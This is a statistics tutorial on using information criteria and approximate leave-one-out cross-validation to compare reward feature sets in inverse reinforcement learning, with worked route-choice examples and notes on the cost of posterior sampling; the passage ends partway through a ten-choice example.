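# Information criteria and approximate leave-one-out for comparing reward feature sets

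## Reward models as probability models of human choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical account of what someone is pursuing, from a record of what that person did. Engineers use it when a goal is easier to demonstrate than to write down, and economists estimate preferences from behaviour in nearly the same way. Route choice is a standard application, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a range of examples. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues fitted a reward function to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths they had held back. A later Google Maps project fitted one with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips.

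In each such study, researchers choose a feature set, which is the list of quantities the reward may depend on. A driver, for example, might care about travel time, distance, tolls, hills or scenery. Researchers cannot check the feature set against the driver's true reward, because they cannot observe it directly, but they can check how well a fitted reward accounts for the driver's choices. Information criteria and approximate leave-one-out cross-validation score this fit, starting from the probability that the fitted reward assigns to the actions people took.

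### From a reward to the probability of an action

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step a person is in a state $s$ (for a driver, the current junction and the destination) and takes an action $a$ (the next road). The next state $s'$ then follows with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of features:

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \theta_1 \phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_K \phi_K(s,a)$$

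The researcher supplies the features $\phi_k$ and estimates the weights $\theta_k$ from the data. A driver who dislikes delay has a negative weight on travel time.

A fast road can lead into a traffic jam, so the model needs the long-run value of an action, written $Q_\theta(s,a)$, as well as its immediate reward. The softmax choice model is the assumption that an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of that value:

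$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q_\theta(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q_\theta(s,a')}$$

The values come from a pair of recursions, the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\theta(s')$$

$$V_\theta(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_\theta(s,a)$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and researchers often fix it in advance. The second line has the log of a sum of exponentials where the ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum over actions. The two are nearly equal when one action is far better than the rest. When two actions tie and the rest are far worse, the soft value is higher than the maximum by about log 2. Researchers solve the equations backwards from the last step if the task has a fixed end, and iterate until the values converge if it is open-ended.

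This model gives every available action some probability, so a person's detours and mistakes are unlikely but not impossible. Larger weights make behaviour more predictable because they spread the actions' values further apart.

A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and actions. Given $N$ of them, the log-likelihood of the weights is the sum of the log probabilities of all the actions:

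$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_{it} \mid s_{it}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_t \left( Q_\theta(s_{it},a_{it}) - V_\theta(s_{it}) \right)$$

The state transition probabilities do not depend on the reward weights, so they add only a constant and can be ignored. To fit the weights, one starts with a guess, solves the soft Bellman equations, and compares the feature totals in the demonstrations with the expected totals under the model. If the expected number of toll roads is higher than the number the drivers took, the weight on tolls goes down. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that for a linear reward this procedure is maximum likelihood estimation. With $\gamma$ below one, the proof uses a "discounted likelihood" that raises the probabilities of later actions to smaller and smaller powers. As Gleave and Toyer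 note, this quantity is not a normalised probability distribution, so a model comparison should use the undiscounted sum above.

Economists derived the same softmax formula from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a person always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the person sees and the researcher does not. Rawat and Rust give the conditions under which the two likelihoods are equal: the shock is added to the reward, is independent across periods given the state, and follows an extreme value distribution. A score computed from the likelihood is then the same whether the randomness is interpreted as noise, a taste for randomness, or information the researcher lacks. This equivalence does not cover every model called softmax. The original Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning put values from the ordinary, hard-maximum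 Bellman equation into the softmax formula, which gives a different probability model with different log-likelihoods.

### What a useless feature does to the fit

A commuter has three routes to work, which take 20, 25 and 30 minutes. Gleave and Toyer prove that when each move has a certain outcome and rewards are not discounted, the step-by-step probabilities multiply to give each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Suppose the commuter cares only about time, and each extra five minutes halves a route's probability. The routes then have probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so the expected counts over 21 trips are 12, 6 and 3. By chance, the recorded counts are 15, 3 and 3.

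A reward with travel time as its only feature fits this record best with a weight of −0.99 per five minutes (the true weight is −0.69). The fitted model predicts 13.9, 5.2 and 1.9 trips, while the record has 15, 3 and 3. Suppose we add a meaningless feature by tossing a coin once for each route, recording heads as 1 and tails as 0, and only the 25-minute route comes up heads. The time-only model predicts too many trips on that route, so the new fit gives the coin a negative weight. The best weights are −0.80 for the coin and −0.80 per five minutes. The model now reproduces the record exactly, but in it heads lowers a route's reward as much as five more minutes of travel.

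| Feature set | Log-likelihood of the 21 recorded trips | Expected log probability of 21 new trips |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | −17.56 | −20.53 |
| Travel time and coin | −16.72 | −21.55 |
| None (each route equally likely) | −23.07 | −23.07 |

The coin raises the log-likelihood of the recorded trips by 0.84 but lowers the log-likelihood of the same commuter's new trips by 1.02. The second figure can be calculated because the example is invented, so the true probabilities are known.

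The maximised log-likelihood in the first column cannot fall when a feature is added, because the larger model can set the new weight to zero and recover the smaller one. It rises unless the smaller model already matches the observed total of the new feature, which almost never happens with noisy data, so a researcher who picked features by this measure would keep every candidate. The measure is optimistic even for a correct model: the time-only reward has the correct form, but its log-likelihood on the recorded trips is about 3 higher than its expected value on new ones. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013) makes the general point that fitted models predict future data less well, on average, than the data they were fitted to, even when the true process is among the candidates. Comparing models of different sizes therefore requires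 a correction.

Surplus features can also make a learned reward worse in practice. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) generated candidate features from first- and second-order terms of the state variables and learned rewards for three simulated control tasks. On CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole upright and the benchmark controller scores 500, a reward built from all the candidates led to a mean score of 115, against 455 for a selected subset. They suggest noise or spurious correlations as a possible cause. On the other two tasks the full set did about as well as the subset, so extra features don't always hurt. The experiment could be graded by task score because the demonstrators were trained controllers with known rewards, and no such score is available for human demonstrators, whose rewards are unknown.

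### Scoring predictions of new choices

The last column of the table is an instance of the quantity that most of the criteria try to estimate, the expected log predictive density, or elpd. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, define it for a new dataset of the same size as the old one. For discrete actions it reads

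$$\text{elpd} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{\tilde a_i} p_t(\tilde a_i) \log p(\tilde a_i \mid y)$$

where $y$ is the observed data, $p_t$ is the true distribution of the new action $\tilde a_i$, and $p(\tilde a_i \mid y)$ is the fitted model's prediction. Higher is better. The prediction can come from the single best-fitting set of weights, as in the commuter example. In a Bayesian analysis it is instead an average over the posterior, the distribution of plausible weights given the data and a prior. The choice affects how much there is to correct: Vehtari (2020), in *Cross-validation FAQ*, warns that large models overfit much more under maximum likelihood than under posterior averaging with sensible priors.

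The word "density" is slightly inaccurate for choices among a few roads. The *loo glossary* for Stan, a Bayesian modelling package, explains that the term also covers log probabilities of discrete outcomes, which are always zero or negative. A uniform guess is a natural baseline. With three routes, it scores log(1/3), or about −1.10 per trip, and both fitted rewards in the table score higher on new trips.

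Since $p_t$ is unknown in real studies, elpd has to be estimated. Older criteria do this on the deviance scale, where deviance is −2 times the log-likelihood and lower is better. The two commuter models have deviances of 35.1 and 33.4. The loo package reports both elpd and LOOIC, which is −2 times the elpd estimate, and ArviZ, a Python library for Bayesian models, lets the user choose between a log scale and a deviance scale. The factor of −2 doesn't change the ranking of models, but it reverses which direction is better and doubles every difference. Vehtari treats an elpd difference below 4 as small, which corresponds to 8 on the deviance scale. By that standard, the harm from the coin, at 1.02, would be too small to matter in a comparison, and 21 trips would be far too few to detect it.

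What a difference in fit can mean also depends on whether the models are nested. Two models are nested if one is a special case of the other, as with travel time alone against travel time plus tolls, and non-nested otherwise, as with time and tolls against time and scenery. *Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava, 2023) includes both kinds of pair. In its experiment, participants solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, while a program rated their moves. The baseline is a softmax choice model whose reward is a weighted sum of features. A second model adds $k$ times the program's rating to each $Q$ value, so the baseline is nested in it as the case $k = 0$. Another model drops the reward features and sets $Q$ equal to $k$ times the rating, so it and the baseline are non-nested. The larger model in the nested pair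 must fit the recorded moves at least as well as the baseline, while either model in the non-nested pair may fit better.

These scores measure how well a feature set predicts choices, not how close the resulting reward is to what the person values. Suppose the commuter really dislikes hills, and the slower routes happen to be the hilly ones. A reward based on time predicts the choices well and earns a good elpd, but it stops predicting well once the city opens a flat but slow road. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward is the log of each observed action probability. This reward reproduces behaviour perfectly but generally differs from the true reward, since many different rewards imply the same choices.

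Four criteria are common in work of this kind. AIC (the Akaike information criterion) estimates predictive accuracy and equals the deviance plus two for each fitted parameter. BIC (the Bayesian information criterion) equals the deviance plus the log of the number of observations for each fitted parameter. Gelman and colleagues stress that BIC is meant to approximate the probability of the data under the model, not to estimate predictive accuracy. WAIC (the widely applicable information criterion) scores the observed data using predictions averaged over the posterior, then subtracts a penalty equal to the sum of the posterior variances of each observation's log-likelihood. PSIS-LOO (Pareto-smoothed importance sampling leave-one-out) estimates how well the model would predict each observation if it were fitted without that observation. It reweights posterior draws instead of refitting the model,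 and its diagnostic, Pareto k, is high where the estimate is unreliable.

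## AIC and BIC for fitted reward weights

For each fitted weight, AIC adds 2 to the deviance and BIC adds log $n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. AIC's penalty is derived from predicting new choices, and BIC's from the probability of the recorded choices.

### Where AIC's penalty comes from

Hirotugu Akaike introduced his criterion in 1973. Cavanaugh and Neath (2019), in *The Akaike information criterion*, derive it from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones. If a person takes action $a$ with true probability $p_t(a)$, the divergence of a reward model with weights $\theta$ is

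$$D(\theta) = \sum_a p_t(a) \log p_t(a) - \sum_a p_t(a) \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

The divergence is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. The first sum is the same for every candidate reward, so the reward with the lowest divergence gives new choices the highest expected log probability. We write $L(\theta)$ for this expected log probability over $n$ new choices. Its value at the fitted weights, $L(\hat\theta)$, is the elpd of the fitted model.

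The log-likelihood $\ell(\hat\theta)$ is the natural estimate of $L(\hat\theta)$, but it is too high on average because the same choices both set the weights and test them. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights with the lowest divergence. The excess then splits into three parts, as in *Information-Corrected Estimation* (2018):

$$\ell(\hat\theta) - L(\hat\theta) = [\ell(\hat\theta) - \ell(\theta_0)] + [\ell(\theta_0) - L(\theta_0)] + [L(\theta_0) - L(\hat\theta)]$$

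The first bracket is the advantage of the fitted weights over $\theta_0$ on the recorded choices, and the last is their shortfall on new ones. The middle bracket is the chance difference between how well $\theta_0$ fits the recorded choices and how well it is expected to fit new ones. It averages zero because $\theta_0$ does not depend on which choices the researcher observed.

The other two brackets are easiest to estimate with a single weight. The log-likelihood is nearly a parabola close to its peak, so if its curvature there is $c$, the first bracket is about $c(\hat\theta - \theta_0)^2/2$. In a large sample from a correct model, the fitted weight varies around $\theta_0$ with variance $1/c$, so the first bracket averages one half. $L$ is a parabola of nearly the same curvature with its peak at $\theta_0$, so the last bracket also averages one half. More data sharpen both peaks but also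 bring the fitted weight closer to $\theta_0$. These effects cancel, so the averages don't depend on $n$.

With $k$ weights, each of these brackets averages $k/2$. The log-likelihood is therefore too optimistic by about one unit per weight, and on the deviance scale the correction doubles:

$$\text{AIC} = -2\,\ell(\hat\theta) + 2k$$

The commuter's 21 recorded trips make a good check.

| Part of the excess | Travel time (1 weight) | Travel time and coin (2 weights) |
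|---|---|---|
| Advantage on the recorded trips | 0.43 | 1.27 |
| Luck of the record | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Shortfall on new trips | 0.46 | 1.48 |
| Total | 2.97 | 4.83 |

In theory, the first and third rows average 0.5 for one weight and 1 for two. The record was lucky, but the luck is the same in both columns because both models contain the true reward, so it cancels when we compare them. AIC is 37.1 for travel time alone and 37.4 with the coin added, so the model without the meaningless feature scores slightly better.

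The derivation requires a single best value of the weights. If a feature set lists distance in both miles and kilometres, many pairs of weights give the same choices, and the second weight should not count as an extra parameter. The likelihood must also have a maximum. If a commuter took the 20-minute route on every recorded trip, there would be no maximum, because the likelihood would keep rising as the weight on travel time went to minus infinity. Stopping a fit early or penalising large weights also leaves the estimate away from the maximum. For such fits, Cavanaugh and Neath point to a generalised criterion by Konishi and Kitagawa. The sample must also be large enough for a parabola to approximate the log-likelihood accurately near its maximum, and the model must contain the true choice probabilities or come close to them.

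### Small samples and imperfect softmax models

When the number of weights is a sizeable fraction of the number of choices, 2 per weight is too little, and AIC can keep falling as the feature set grows. The small-sample version, AICc, adds a further term. Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023), in *Information criteria for model selection*, give it as

$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

With five weights, the extra term is 4.3 for 20 choices and 0.3 for 200. Statisticians derived this correction for regression with Gaussian noise, so it is at best a sensible approximation for softmax choices. The formula in *Model Selection Techniques* by Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) counts one more parameter. That count fits a regression, which also has a noise variance, but the version above suits rewards better because a softmax choice model has no such parameter.

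The assumption of a correct model is harder to repair, because softmax choice is only an approximation of how people decide. In 1976 Takeuchi worked out the penalty without that assumption:

$$\text{TIC} = -2\,\ell(\hat\theta) + 2\,\text{tr}(V^{-1}J)$$

Here $V$ is the average curvature of the log probability of a choice, and $J$ is the average outer product of its gradient with itself. For a correct model, $V$ and $J$ agree in large samples, so the trace is $k$ and TIC reduces to AIC.

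For a one-off choice between fixed routes, $V$ is the variance of the chosen route's features that the model predicts, and $J$ is their variance in the actual choices. Suppose a town has three roads, which take 20, 25 and 30 minutes. Half the commuters always take the 20-minute road, half always take the 30-minute road, and a researcher records one trip from each of many people. A single weight on travel time, fitted to all the trips, is zero, so the model predicts equal use of the three roads. In units of five minutes, the predicted variance is 2/3 and the actual variance is 1. The trace is therefore 1.5, and the right penalty for this one weight is 3, so AIC's penalty of 2 is too small. AIC's penalty can also be too large. If everyone took the 25-minute road, the fitted weight would again be zero, but the choices would not vary and the right penalty would be zero.

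A practical weakness of TIC is that researchers have to estimate the trace from the same data. In the 21-trip record the time-only model is correct, so the true trace is 1, but the estimate is 1.24. The model with the coin reproduces the record exactly, so its estimated trace is exactly 2. TIC is then 37.6 for the time-only model and 37.4 for the model with the coin, so the model with the meaningless feature scores better. Cavanaugh and Neath warn about the variability of this estimate. They add that a badly wrong model usually has a much higher deviance, which tends to outweigh any error in AIC's penalty. Ding and colleagues report that TIC is rare in practice because of the computation it takes.

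Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids estimating the two matrices. Stone's *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-validation and Akaike's Criterion* (1977) showed that it selects the same model as AIC in large samples when the score is the log probability and each model is fitted by maximum likelihood. The justification for leave-one-out does not require the model to be correct. Cavanaugh and Neath write that criteria of this type tend to do better than both AIC and TIC in small and moderate samples.

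### Where BIC's log n comes from

BIC starts from the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to the data when its weights are still unknown. For a model $M$ with a prior $p(\theta)$ over its weights, it is the likelihood averaged over that prior:

$$p(y \mid M) = \int \exp(\ell(\theta))\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

If all candidate models are equally probable beforehand, the one with the highest marginal likelihood is the most probable afterwards. The integral rarely has an exact solution, but in a large sample almost all of it comes from weights close to $\hat\theta$. The Laplace approximation replaces the log-likelihood there with a parabola,

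$$\ell(\theta) \approx \ell(\hat\theta) - \tfrac{n}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top B\,(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

where $B$ is the average curvature per observation, and treats the prior as constant over the narrow peak. What remains is the integral of a bell curve, which has a known value. After taking logs,

$$\log p(y \mid M) \approx \ell(\hat\theta) - \tfrac{k}{2}\log n + \left[\log p(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{k}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac12 \log\det B\right]$$

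The bracket does not grow with $n$. Dropping it and multiplying by −2 gives

$$\text{BIC} = -2\,\ell(\hat\theta) + k\log n$$

The $\log n$ term arises because the range of weight values that fit the data well narrows as $n$ grows, while the prior stays fixed. For each weight, this range shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times narrower. The share of prior probability inside the range shrinks at the same rate. Each weight therefore reduces the model's marginal likelihood by a factor of $\sqrt n$, which subtracts $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ on the log scale.

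Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, proved that the dropped terms stay bounded as the sample grows. His proof covers independent, identically distributed observations from an exponential family, with candidate models defined by linear constraints on a shared set of parameters. Repeated trips between the same two points meet these conditions when a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, since leaving out a feature sets its weight to zero.

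The bounded terms that BIC omits can still matter in a sample of ordinary size. Making the prior on one weight ten times wider cuts the marginal likelihood by a factor of about ten, a change of 4.6 on the deviance scale, but leaves BIC the same. The omitted terms sum to exactly zero for one prior, a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights that carries as much information as a single observation. BIC is closest to a full Bayesian comparison when the researcher's prior is about that vague.

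The equal starting probabilities also matter when the candidates are all the subsets of a long feature list. Twenty features form 20 sets of size one and 15,504 of size five, so giving every set equal probability makes size five about 775 times as probable as size one before any data arrive. Zhang and colleagues caution that researchers comparing very many candidates need to make the prior over models explicit.

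Like AIC, BIC requires a large sample, a true maximum and a unique best value. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) calls a model "regular" if different parameters always give different predictions and the expected curvature is positive in every direction. Without these properties, the peak is not a bell curve and neither AIC nor BIC is justified. A weighted sum of distinct features is usually regular, while a neural network is not.

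### Two hundred route choices

Suppose a researcher has 200 independent route choices and two candidate feature sets. Set A has three weights and reaches a log-likelihood of −118. Set B has five weights and reaches −115.

| Feature set | Weights | Log-likelihood | Deviance | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −118 | 236 | 242.0 | 242.1 | 251.9 |
| B | 5 | −115 | 230 | 240.0 | 240.3 | 256.5 |

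B has the lower AIC, but A has the lower BIC. Going from A to B reduces the deviance by 6, while the two extra weights add 4 to AIC and 2 log 200, or 10.6, to BIC.

Adding weights lowers a criterion only if twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds the added penalty. The gain per added weight must therefore exceed 1 for AIC and half of log $n$ (here 2.65) for BIC. B gains 1.5 per added weight, so its extra weights lower AIC but raise BIC. In the Tower of Hanoi study by Gupta and colleagues, the term that adds the program's ratings to the action values has one extra parameter, so it would have to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to lower AIC.

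| Observations | AIC break-even gain per weight | BIC break-even gain per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 200 | 1 | 2.65 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4.61 |
| 110 million | 1 | 9.26 |

BIC penalizes each parameter more than AIC does once there are at least 8 observations, as Schwarz noted. The last row uses the number of trips in the Google Maps project. In the example, $n$ is obvious because the choices are independent. When a demonstration has many linked steps, $n$ could be the number of steps, trajectories or people, and the BIC penalty depends on which one is used.

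Neither result is decisive. Cavanaugh and Neath cite a common rule of thumb that any model within 2 units of the lowest AIC remains a viable candidate, which includes A. A BIC difference of 4.6 corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 for A, if the two sets were equally probable beforehand and the terms BIC drops are similar for both. If A's features are all in B, a likelihood ratio test of the two extra features gives a p-value of 0.05. A researcher could make the same data appear to support either set by reporting only one of these numbers.

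### Consistency and efficiency

A larger sample would help show whether the two extra features affect choices. If they don't, their total gain averages about 1 at any sample size. If they do, and the whole gain of 3 is real, the gain grows in proportion to the data. At 400 choices it would be about 6, just over the 5.99 that BIC then requires.

A rule is consistent if its probability of selecting the true model tends to 1 as the sample grows, where the true model is the smallest candidate that contains the true choice probabilities. Under the assumptions above, BIC is consistent but AIC is not. When two added features are useless, twice their gain follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom in large samples, so it exceeds AIC's threshold of 4 with probability 13.5%, however large the sample. It exceeds BIC's threshold with probability $1/n$, or 0.5% at 200 choices. A single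 useless feature exceeds AIC's threshold about 16% of the time, so a researcher who tries 20 of them one at a time should expect about three to pass.

*Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026), which studies factor analysis, shows that these accidental gains grow no faster than log log $n$ as the sample grows. A penalty of log $n$ per weight will therefore eventually stay above them, but a constant penalty might not. The Hannan-Quinn criterion is close to the smallest penalty that would, at just above 2 log log $n$ per weight. For the 200 choices, that is about 3.3, and A wins by less than one unit.

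BIC's consistency concerns choice probabilities, so it does not guarantee that BIC will select the right reward features. If the commuter's slower routes are also the hilly ones, BIC may never identify which feature matters, even with more trips on those routes. If people do not choose by softmax, the candidate softmax models do not include the true one.

Efficiency is the corresponding property for prediction. A candidate's excess loss is its expected loss on new choices minus the loss that the true probabilities would incur. A rule is efficient if the excess loss of the model it selects approaches the smallest among the candidates. Zhang and colleagues summarise results for regression and time series in which AIC is efficient when no candidate is true and larger models keep giving better approximations. BIC is not efficient in that case because it leaves out small effects for too long.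 When there is a true candidate and a larger one contains it, BIC is efficient because it finds the true model, while AIC is not because it keeps adding surplus weights some of the time.

The true model does not always predict best, even when it is one of the candidates. Ding and colleagues simulated time series in which each value depended on the previous ten. The model with ten lags predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 values, but not with 100 or 500, where the errors in estimating so many coefficients outweighed the benefit of including them. For the same reason, a reward with every feature a person cares about can predict worse than one with fewer features.

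The choice between AIC and BIC can matter for a weak feature. Suppose drivers slightly dislike left turns, and a model with the correct weight on left turns gains 0.005 in expected log probability per choice. Estimating the weight lowers elpd by about 0.5, so including it improves predictions once there are more than 100 choices. On average, AIC also starts to favor including it at about 100 choices, but BIC doesn't until about 530. Just before that point, omitting left turns lowers elpd by about 2.6, roughly five times as much as estimating the weight does.

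With more data, there is always some weaker feature in the same position, and the loss from omitting it grows with log $n$. Every consistent rule has this problem, because its threshold must rise without limit to exclude useless features with near certainty, and the loss from missing a real effect just below the threshold rises too. AIC is minimax-rate optimal for regression with squared error, but Yang (2005) proved in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* that no consistent rule can be. This standard is stricter than efficiency and requires a rule's worst-case error, over all possible truths, to shrink as fast as that of the best possible method. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves a similar conflict for choosing the number of components in a mixture. Softmax rewards are a different class of model, but the example of the left turns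 relies only on the large-sample behaviour of log-likelihoods, so the same conflict should arise for them.

Several proposals partly avoid the theorem's limits. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) shows that consistency and minimax performance are compatible if one excludes certain parameter values, but a researcher cannot know whether the true weights are among them. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) averages predictions over models instead of selecting one, which helps with forecasting but does not produce a single list of features. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) uses the data to choose between AIC and BIC.

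Zhang and colleagues describe the bridge criterion, which replaces the penalty with $n^{2/3}(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k)$ and considers only models no larger than the one AIC selects. It is consistent when one of the candidate models is true, and efficient even when none is. This is compatible with Yang because efficiency is defined for a fixed truth as the sample grows, while under the minimax standard the worst-case truth can change with the sample size. For the 200 route choices, the bridge criterion is 298.7 for A and 308.1 for B, which favors A by a wider margin than BIC does.

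## WAIC and Pareto-smoothed leave-one-out from posterior draws of the reward

AIC and BIC score a reward at its single best-fitting set of weights. WAIC and PSIS-LOO average over many plausible sets, so they can still work when the likelihood has no maximum, or when there is too little data for its peak to look like a parabola. But they require the researcher to choose a prior and sample from the posterior, which for a reward function means solving a planning problem repeatedly.

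### From reward draws to a table of log-likelihoods

Multiplying the likelihood by a prior gives the posterior distribution of the weights, up to a constant:

$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\,\exp(\ell(\theta))$$

The posterior distribution over reward weights rarely has a simple formula. The standard solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that move through the possible weights, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They produce draws $\theta^1$ to $\theta^S$, with $S$ usually in the thousands.

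For each draw, the researcher solves the soft Bellman equations, turns the action values into choice probabilities, and records the log probability of every observed action. The results form a table with one row per draw and one column per observation. In the commuter example, a draw of −0.7 for the weight per five minutes gives log probabilities of −0.56, −1.26 and −1.96 for trips on the 20-, 25- and 30-minute routes. A draw of −1.3 gives −0.30, −1.60 and −2.90. The two rows differ most for the slowest route, and this variation across draws determines the penalty in both criteria.

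WAIC and PSIS-LOO can be computed from this table alone. The table can be large, since 4,000 draws and 10,000 actions make 40 million numbers, or about 320 megabytes. Filling it adds little computation if the sampler saves the action values it has already computed for each draw. In the loo package manual, *Efficient Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation and WAIC for Bayesian Models*, Vehtari, Gabry and colleagues (2026) advise Stan users to compute the log-likelihoods in a program block that runs once per saved draw rather than at every intermediate step of the sampler.

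### What the draws cost

Drawing rewards from the posterior takes most of the computing time. PolicyWalk, the original algorithm for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, proposes a new reward at each step and plans with it to find the action values. It needs these values to calculate the likelihood and decide whether to accept the proposal.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the order. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes the action values and works out the reward from them:

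$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi_Q(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')$$

Here $\pi_Q$ is the policy that the action values imply. Computing rewards from values takes one matrix multiplication, whereas computing values from rewards requires solving an equation with the values on both sides. The likelihood depends directly on $Q$, and the prior depends on $R$, with a correction for the change of variables. The calculation is also differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the posterior's gradient to make long moves that it seldom rejects.

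Bajgar and colleagues timed the samplers on small grid worlds. They measured seconds per effective sample, the time a sampler takes to produce as much information as one independent draw, because successive MCMC draws are correlated.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
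| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, 4,000 effective draws would take 11 days with PolicyWalk, about 20 hours with its Hamiltonian version and 51 minutes with ValueWalk. Each feature set in a comparison needs its own run.

ValueWalk's advantage does not carry over directly to feature sets. In the grid worlds, every state had its own free reward, so any set of action values corresponded to some reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of three features, most sets of action values don't correspond to any choice of weights. The researcher then has to sample the weights and solve the planning problem for each proposal, as in the Hamiltonian version of PolicyWalk, although three weights are much easier to explore than 144 separate rewards.

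Fitting a simple distribution to the posterior is faster than sampling it. On three control tasks with continuous states, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours on one graphics card, while AVRIL, which fits such a distribution, took one to five minutes. But AVRIL keeps only one estimate of the action values. If the choice probabilities come from that estimate, all rows of the table are identical, so the penalties are zero and both criteria reduce to the log-likelihood of the recorded choices. AVRIL's distribution over rewards was also much too narrow in a nine-state grid world, where the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle were extremely unlikely under it.

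The table must also use the same choice model as the sampler. Bajgar and colleagues use ordinary Bellman values, so a researcher should not score their draws with soft Bellman values.

### The two estimates

WAIC starts from how well the posterior average predicts the recorded choices:

$$\text{lpd} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \bar{p}_i, \qquad \bar{p}_i = \frac{p(y_i \mid \theta^1) + \dots + p(y_i \mid \theta^S)}{S}$$

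Like the maximised log-likelihood, this log pointwise predictive density is too high as an estimate of elpd. WAIC subtracts the variance of each column of the table, summed over columns:

$$\text{elpd}_{\text{waic}} = \text{lpd} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Var}_s\left[\log p(y_i \mid \theta^s)\right]$$

The sum is WAIC's effective number of parameters. In a large sample from a correct, regular model, it approaches the number of weights, so the correction approaches AIC's. An informative prior reduces it because the data then move the weights less.

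Leave-one-out cross-validation instead predicts each choice from all the others:

$$\text{elpd}_{\text{loo}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

where $y_{-i}$ is the data without observation $i$. Done literally, this requires $n$ separate posterior runs. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut when the observations are independent given the weights, because removing an observation divides the posterior by that observation's likelihood:

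$$p(\theta \mid y_{-i}) \propto \frac{p(\theta \mid y)}{p(y_i \mid \theta)}$$

Draws from the full posterior can therefore stand in for draws from the leave-one-out posterior if each has the importance weight $r_i^s = 1/p(y_i \mid \theta^s)$. Draws that made the choice look unlikely count for more, since that choice had lowered their posterior probability. The weighted average of the predictions simplifies to a harmonic mean:

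$$p(y_i \mid y_{-i}) \approx \frac{1}{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} 1/p(y_i \mid \theta^s)}$$

A few small values can dominate a harmonic mean. One draw that gives the choice a probability of 0.0001 counts as much as 5,000 draws that give it 0.5, so a single new draw can make the estimate jump.

To stabilise it, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a curve to the largest weights. For each observation they take the top $M$ weights, where $M$ is the smaller of $S/5$ and $3\sqrt{S}$, or about 190 out of 4,000. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these, with density

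$$p(r \mid u, \sigma, k) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1 + k\,\frac{r-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k-1}$$

above the cutoff $u$. They then replace the $M$ weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve, from the $\tfrac{1}{2M}$ quantile up to the $1-\tfrac{1}{2M}$ quantile, and cap them at the largest original weight. With the resulting weights $w_i^s$, the estimate is

$$\text{elpd}_{\text{psis-loo}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\sum_s w_i^s\, p(y_i \mid \theta^s)}{\sum_s w_i^s}$$

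The effective number of parameters by this method is lpd minus the leave-one-out estimate. The fit also gives $k$, the shape parameter of the tail. When $k$ is positive, the probability that a weight exceeds $r$ falls roughly like $r^{-1/k}$, so a larger $k$ means a heavier tail. The weights have a finite variance if $k$ is below 1/2 and a finite mean if it is below 1.

### Ten choices in one state

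In the simplest case, a person faces the same choice ten times and takes action A eight times and action B twice. Neither action has later consequences, so the probability of A depends only on the difference between their rewards, $d$, and equals $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Suppose the prior makes every value of this probability equally likely. The posterior probability of each action is then its count plus one, divided by the total count plus two. The added one is the action's "prior count", and the two is the sum of both prior counts.

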